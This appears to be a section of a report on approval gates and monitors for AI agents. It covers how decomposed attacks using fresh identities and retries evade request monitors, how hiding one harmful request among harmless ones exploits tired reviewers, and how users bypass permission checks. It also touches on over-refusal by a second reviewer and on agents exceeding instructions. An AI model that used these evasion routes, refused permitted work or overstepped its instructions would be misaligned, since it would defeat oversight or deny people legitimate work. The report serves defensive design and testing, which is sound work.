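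Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every part. These 91 tasks needed 365 operations (single pieces of functionality) and had 11,393 matched benign requests. The answer to each benign request had to pass the same tests as the answer to the attacker's version. The researchers rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising the wording of the attacker's request.

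A monitor could refuse at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives selected results from the main test, which used 21 of the tasks and allowed one attempt.

| Monitor | Attack success | Matched benign requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges a running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
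| Groups similar requests into clusters | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matches requests to known operations and keeps a ledger | 93.88% | 1.42%, over the limit | 0% |
| Keeps one global ledger, with perfect knowledge of operations | 0% | 22.34%, over the limit | 0% |
| Knows who combines the answers (calculated) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best monitor within both limits stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. The clustering monitor and TwinGate refused nothing, because the researchers found no useful setting that kept them within the limits.

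With the global ledger, the monitor records every operation that the service has provided to anyone and refuses any operation that would complete a harmful task. Honest users collectively request the same operations, so the ledger soon looks as if someone is one step from finishing such a task, and the monitor then refuses the last operation to everyone. With a separate ledger for each account, the monitor refused no honest requests, but attackers with new accounts always succeeded. Even a monitor that knows exactly what each request provides therefore also needs to know who combines the answers.

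The 22.34% applies only to matched benign requests, which may be a small part of a service's traffic. In one simulation they made up 0.061% of harmless requests, so a perfect global ledger would refuse only about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues warn that this low overall rate can make the ledger seem less disruptive than it is, since about a quarter of the matched requests still fail. A gate's operator might accept those refusals if they are rare and the requests are not urgent.

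The tests also included 11 families of tasks that the monitors hadn't seen in training. When each attack request had many matched benign requests, attacks on every monitor within the limits succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt, and always by the second. When each attack request had only one matched benign request, the summary monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

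To check that the test could recognise a good monitor, the researchers tried a setting where two of the monitors worked well. On the first attempt, attack success was about 9% against one and zero against the other. A single retry raised it to almost 99% against both.

The results for the realistic monitors are weaker evidence than the theorem or the ledger. All the monitors that used a language model to judge requests used a small one, with 2 billion parameters, and read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly every matched benign request began with a long block of background text added by the researchers' process, so the model usually didn't see the actual request. When the researchers removed this text, the scores could hardly distinguish attack requests from matched benign ones, which fits their conclusion. But the test doesn't show how well a strong model would do with the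 full text.

### Why clustering worked in another test

The clustering monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* caught most of the campaigns in its original test, partly because the harmless conversations were ordinary coding and web tasks. The test's policy also prohibited hacking exercises for everyone, so a monitor could do well by detecting hacking work, without information about who would combine the results. The test didn't measure how many honest people with matched requests the monitor would have refused.

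The attacks also left traces. In the published examples, sub-agents with different assignments all examined the same file. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, the monitor works when the parts of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence to form a cluster, but an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide some of that evidence.

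The two tests also measured success differently. In the clustering test, a campaign counted as caught after one refusal, whereas Sun and colleagues let the attacker resend a refused part under another identity and finish the plan. The first measure suits a provider that investigates after a refusal, but it is too generous for one that only refuses the request. Sun and colleagues also used a much weaker model as the judge, so their result doesn't refute the original one, but it does suggest that clustering should not be expected to catch a short plan that leaves no common trace.

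Attackers replace identities in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

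Anthropic says it still traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, and in one case also through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But the smallest campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, while the tasks in the experiment by Sun and colleagues needed about four requests each. Someone who sends 150,000 requests will almost certainly reuse an identifying detail, such as an internet address, and this is much easier to avoid with only four.

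### Whether the limit applies to a gate

Sun and colleagues studied services whose answers leave and meet elsewhere. They didn't study gates, so the comparison here is an inference.

A gate often has the information that their monitors lacked, because it can observe the combined effects of separate requests. A payment agent that keeps a total for each payee would stop the third payment of $4,900 even if every request came from a new identity. The agent resembles the monitor in the last row of the table, which needed no false denials because it had information about where the answers went. A release gate that checks a database's live settings and an interlock that reads the position of both valves have the same advantage.

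The advantage disappears when the effects don't meet in front of the gate.

| Situation | What the gate sees | Where the parts meet |
|---|---|---|
| A plan pays three new suppliers with separate accounts | Three ordinary first payments | The suppliers' secret owner moves the money to a fourth account |
| Two payment gates each approve part of a plan | Its own payments only | The payee's account, which neither gate can inspect |
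| A release gate lets three companies each receive a harmless set of data | Three permitted transfers | Someone combines the data outside |
| A workshop machine makes parts for several customers | Several ordinary orders | Someone assembles the parts elsewhere |

The two-worlds argument applies again when there are several payees. The payment agent's records look the same whether the three accounts secretly have one owner or belong to three honest new suppliers. The agent may be worse off than the monitors in the theorem. The attacker in the theorem needed every part of the plan to work, so one refusal ruined it, but a fraudster who receives two of the three payments still has $9,800.

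Sharing information between gates can restore some of the advantage. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), run with the Bank of England, measured how much it helps to see transfers across banks. (BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, is owned by central banks.) The researchers simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 money-laundering schemes. Each bank had full records of its own customers. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and a code for each party.

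When each method flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, the banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system alone found 39%. Banks that also used the payment system's risk scores found 49%. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, the scores helped most with schemes spread over many accounts and banks, and doubled accuracy for some schemes.

That is a useful gain, but the combined method still missed half of the illicit accounts. About 1% of all accounts were illicit, so roughly half of the accounts it flagged must have been innocent. The data were synthetic and included no business accounts, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what a company's payment agent could achieve.

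### Adding the missing information or control

Sun and colleagues name several remedies that could avoid their limit, but they didn't test any. The remedies either provide information that isn't in the request record or restrict what people can do with an answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these remedies burden users and that attackers may try to evade them.

Linking requests reliably requires knowing which accounts belong to the same person, for example by checking identity documents. This would expose one person with 20 accounts, but not three accomplices who use one account each and share answers. Identity checks also exclude honest users who can't or don't want to identify themselves. A company can link its own agents to employees fairly easily, but a public service would have to collect much more personal information.

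Costly identities make each new account or retry more expensive. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show that attackers can often pay less than the designer expects. If a phone number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, then:

cost per account = *K*/*m* + *c*, instead of *K* + *c*

They applied this to prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for one account cost $0.14, and other costs added about half a cent. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and they assumed it could verify five accounts. A designer who assumed that attackers bought a separate code for every account would overestimate their cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

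Even without sharing, four accounts at these old prices would cost less than 60 cents. Sixteen attempts at each of four parts, with a new account every time, would cost about $9. This might deter someone who sends spam, but hardly someone who hopes to steal $14,700. Registering a company and opening a business bank account should cost more, although one shell company may be able to open several accounts. (The comparison with payments is an inference.)

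A higher price can also fall on honest users instead of attackers. In the model, adding one cent to the price of a code cost an honest user one cent and an attacker with $0.42 SIM cards nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts removed that attacker's savings without raising the price for someone who needed only one account. As Maleki and colleagues point out, a service can enforce this limit only if it can tell which accounts share a number, so the limit also depends on some linkage.

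Scoped authority gives an agent permission for one defined job. A new identity has no power until a known principal grants it some, so creating more identities achieves nothing. In the supplier case, signed permissions that draw on one shared budget would do this. The approach is practical inside a company but difficult for a service that anyone may join. It also fails if several people with real authority cooperate.

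By controlling execution, a service can keep the parts where it can observe them. A coding assistant could run a program in a closed environment instead of handing over the code. The service could then observe each new function together with the others and stop the program before it did any harm. However, this would disadvantage honest developers who need the code on their own computers. Filtering the answers gives the service less control because, as Sun and colleagues note, it can't take back text it has already shown.

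A payment gate already has this control, because the money stays put until the gate approves. It can use the time to check each delivery with the warehouse, even when nothing links the suppliers to one another, and honest suppliers only have to wait a little longer for their money. (This application to payments is also an inference.)

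## Deciding when context is still missing, and testing the gate

A gate may have delegation chains, signed plans and running totals and still be unable to determine whether a request belongs to a harmful plan. It can then approve, ask for more information, wait, approve a smaller or reversible version, pass the request to a person, or refuse. The best choice depends on how likely harm is and how bad each mistake would be, so whoever runs the gate should make at least rough numerical estimates of both.

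### The approval threshold

Suppose a release gate receives a request to install a reporting tool. Let *p* be the probability that the request belongs to a harmful plan, *b* the benefit of approving it if it is legitimate, and *L* the loss from approving it if it is harmful. If refusing is worth zero, then

value of approving = (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *L*

Approving is worthwhile as long as *p* is below the approval threshold:

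*p*\* = *b*/(*b* + *L*)

With a benefit of $50 and a loss of $100,000, the threshold probability of harm is about 0.05%, or 1 request in 2,000. Approval gains about $40 on average when that probability is 0.01% and loses about $50 when it is 0.1%. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful overall, a clue only five times as common in harmful requests as in legitimate ones is enough to raise the probability to the threshold.

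The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the company loses all of a fraudulent $4,900 payment and a legitimate one is still worth $50, the threshold is about 1%. At the same level of suspicion, it can therefore be right to pay an invoice but not to install the tool.

For one part of a divided plan, *L* should be the loss that approving that part adds. In the example of three changes that together expose customer records, approving the first risks very little, because it does no damage by itself and a gate that checks the live settings can still stop the last one. If other gates handle the remaining changes, the operator should multiply the full loss by the chance that those gates let them through.

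### What asking is worth

Suppose a question costs $2 in staff time, every honest requester can answer it, and a fifth of harmful requests still pass because someone lies convincingly. At a probability of 0.1%, asking is worth

0.999 × $50 − 0.001 × 0.2 × $100,000 − $2 ≈ $28

With these numbers, asking is better than approving when the probability of harm is above 0.0025%, and better than refusing when it is below about 0.24%. The gate should therefore question some requests whose probability of harm is well below the approval threshold. If one honest requester in ten can't answer, the value of asking at a 0.1% probability of harm falls from $28 to about $23.

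The other choices fit the same formula with different costs and different shares of harmful requests that get through.

| Choice | Assumptions | Value at 0.01% | Value at 0.1% | Value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | None | $40 | −$50 | −$951 |
| Ask | Costs $2, a fifth of harmful requests pass | $46 | $28 | −$153 |
| Wait for an independent record | Costs $10, a twentieth pass | $39 | $35 | −$11 |
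| Approve a reversible version | The company can recover 90% of the loss | $49 | $40 | −$51 |
| Pass to a careful person | Costs $15, a tenth pass | $34 | $25 | −$66 |
| Refuse | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(The amounts are illustrative, and the comparison is derived here from expected values rather than taken from a published study.)

Waiting makes sense only if it is expected to reveal something, such as whether the warehouse received the goods. Otherwise it has the same effect as refusing, only later. The reversible version is a good option because it keeps the whole benefit, as when a release gate installs the tool on a test server first. A payment that the recipient can move abroad within minutes isn't reversible in this sense.

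Approving a smaller amount helps little by itself. A tenth of a payment has roughly a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the loss, so the threshold for approval stays the same. It helps more if the gate can check the result before approving the rest, and if it adds up the small payments so that nobody can get around the limit by repeating them.

Refusing has a value of zero only when doing nothing is safe. If a machine is holding a heavy load, refusing the command to lower it could be more dangerous than carrying it out. A gate for physical equipment therefore needs a safe fallback for each command, as well as permission to refuse it.

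### When silence is evidence

If the gate requests a plan and gets no answer, it has to decide whether the silence is suspicious. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a similar problem, in which a salesman can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that any concealed facts are as bad as possible, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) is the other standard source for this argument, and Milgrom credits an earlier Grossman working paper with essentially the same proof.

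To apply the argument to a gate, suppose there are three equally common kinds of request, whose probabilities of harm given the full evidence are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. If nobody discloses anything, the gate assigns every request the average probability, 0.37%. Requesters with the best evidence gain by showing it, which raises the average for those who stay silent to 0.55%. Requesters in the middle group then gain by disclosing too. Only the worst group stays silent, so the gate can infer a 1% probability of harm from silence.

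This works only if disclosure takes no effort, the gate can verify what is disclosed, and the gate has established that the requester has the information. Milgrom notes that his model assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know". He leaves aside the case where the buyer doesn't know how much the salesman knows.

All three conditions can easily fail for AI agents. A company secretly planning to buy a competitor could lose far more than $50 by explaining a payment, so it may stay silent for an honest reason. If the gate accepts an unverified sentence about the purpose, someone with a harmful plan can write one as easily as anyone else, so silence is weak evidence of a harmful plan.

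Honest agents may also not know the answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on its coding agent's actions. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so every delegated task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the orchestrator hands over the task, while the user's words are still available. A gate should likewise ask whoever set the task, since the sub-agent may know nothing beyond the instruction it received.

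As with missing delegation chains, silence is stronger evidence of harm when honest requesters usually answer, so the operator should measure how often they don't. If 30% of honest requesters and 60% of harmful ones fail to answer, silence raises the probability of harm only from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is still below the threshold for the reporting tool. If the likelihood ratio is 50, as in the earlier example of a company that requires chains, silence raises the probability to about 0.5%. Under the table's assumptions, waiting for an independent record is the only choice better than refusing at that probability.

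The gate should also choose which questions the agent answers. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A form with one open box for "supporting information" encourages an agent to select facts in the same way.

### Legitimate work that the gate blocks

False denials often come from the gate's design rather than from anything suspicious in the request. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 test runs in which its system raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorised the recipient in ordinary prose, but the system didn't use such text for its list of permitted recipients. The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous policies.

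Adding a second reviewer can cause many more lawful requests to be rejected. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,215 access requests, of which 767 were lawful. One model wrongly approved a single forbidden request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error, but the second model also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

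In the test, where over a third of the requests were forbidden, preventing one $100,000 loss would easily pay for blocking 171 requests at $50 each. Among a million requests with only 100 harmful ones, the second reviewer would, at the same error rates, save about $22,000 in expected losses and block legitimate work worth about $11 million. The saving is very uncertain because it is based on a single error, but even a saving 100 times as large would not cover the cost.

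### Approval by habit

Passing a request to a person helps only if the person examines it. The largest published figures on approval of agents' permission prompts come from Anthropic. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through the 18 actions of a simulated day.

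| Source | What people decided on | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier figure | Claude Code's permission prompts | 93% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code's permission prompts | 97% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Plans that Claude Code proposed | 61% |
| Anthropic, experiment | One clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions beyond the assigned task | 40% |
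| Yan, rules set in advance | The same actions, when a rule required approval | 67% |

A 97% approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. If only 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of all commands. Testers caught the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of carelessness.

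Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing the prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. A finance officer who reviews five payments a day would probably do better. But a company would do better to refuse the reporting-tool request than to send it to reviewers as inattentive as these testers. At a 0.1% probability of harm, sending it to them would lose the company about $38 on average, even at $2 a review.

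The automated check can also fail when context is missing. In earlier tests by Anthropic, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Letting people decide in advance didn't solve the problem in Yan's experiment. Participants could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Such rules save attention only when people are willing to choose "allow" or "never" beforehand.

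Sending more requests to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the gate sent the reviewer every request, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of requests. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among 50 harmless ones, which worked 40% of the time against a gate that forwarded most routine actions. These results come from the fatigue Turan assumed, not from measurements of real people.

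Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action is reversible and let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A gate therefore shouldn't count 50 quick approvals as evidence that the next similar request is safe.

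### Requests that move to a laxer gate

People who tire of a strict gate look for a way around it. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

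These figures show that users avoid prompts, but they don't show that harmful plans move to laxer gates. Some of the sessions may also have run in a closed environment where skipping the checks was reasonable. Still, people with harmful plans can use the same route that honest people open for convenience. Suppose a strict gate stops 80% of harmful requests and the way around it stops 20%. If a quarter of all requests, harmful and harmless alike, take the easier route, the company stops 65% of the harmful ones. A gate that stopped 70% would do better if nobody avoided it. If people with harmful plans can choose their route and all take the easier one, the company stops only 20%.

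An operator who makes a gate stricter should then look for changes elsewhere, such as more spending on company cards or more emergency releases. The operator can also close some routes around the gate directly. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode ignores users' broadest permission rules because those rules would let commands skip the check.

### A test procedure

A fair test has to give the gate the same request with different plans behind it. The following procedure combines methods from several studies and has not itself been validated as a whole:

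1. Write pairs of plans, one legitimate and one harmful, that need exactly the same request.
2. Run each pair with all the available context, then remove one item at a time.
3. Add legitimate requests of the same kind from the company's real work.
4. Repeat the test with fresh identities, and let both honest and harmful requesters retry.
5. Let approved requests take effect in a test environment, and check the result.
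6. After every change to the gate, repeat the test and compare the decisions request by request.

Jing and colleagues provide a model for the pairs. Each of their 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in two lawful and two forbidden contexts, so a gate that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong.

Removing context one item at a time shows which items the gate uses. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents by running the same task with every requested permission and then with one missing, while leaving the instructions unchanged. For a payment gate, the items could be the delegation chain, the plan, the weekly total and the age of the supplier record. Some items can substitute for each other, so the tester should also remove likely substitutes together. If the gate still treats the two versions of a pair differently after all the distinguishing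 context is removed, something else in the test is giving away the answer.

More context isn't always better. When Anthropic let its automated check read the agent's own messages and the results from its tools, the check performed worse on cases where agents had exceeded their instructions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the check missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

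Fresh identities and retries matter because a gate that stops a plan once may not stop it again, as the retry formula from Sun and colleagues showed. Honest users retry too, so the tester should count both refused requests and how many of these users' jobs never get through. Anthropic's check hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The tester should find out whether starting a new session resets the count.

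### What to measure

The main measure is the share of harmful plans that achieve their effect, regardless of how many requests the gate refuses along the way. The tester also needs the false denial rate and the time to detection, with the latter measured in both steps completed and damage done. If a payment gate detects a plan at the third payment of $4,900, the agent has already sent $9,800. Plans that the gate never detects should be counted separately, because treating them as late detections makes the average look better than it is.

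A gate can look secure because its output is broken. In one run by Jing and colleagues, two versions of a gate both prevented all 80 forbidden operations, but one completed 71 of 80 lawful operations and the other only 10. The second version often produced an answer the software couldn't read, which blocked the operation automatically. It correctly refused only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations. A test should therefore record unreadable answers separately from refusals.

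Totals can also hide the damage from a change. When Jing and colleagues replaced a simple review format with one that guaranteed readable answers, the net change in completed lawful requests ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 27. In five of six runs, some requests that had succeeded before now failed, even when the total rose.

Finally, a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If a gate makes no false denials in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its false denial rate is about 3/*n*, according to Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, who proposed the rule for surgical complications. The limit is the rate *r* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

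(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 1%

A gate with no false denials in 300 trials could therefore still block up to about 1% of legitimate requests, or 10,000 in a million. One false denial in 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a false denial.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the gate's real work. If a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results may contain little more information than 30, which would put the limit near 10%. The same arithmetic applies to harmful plans, but the limit covers only the kinds of plan the tester thought to include.
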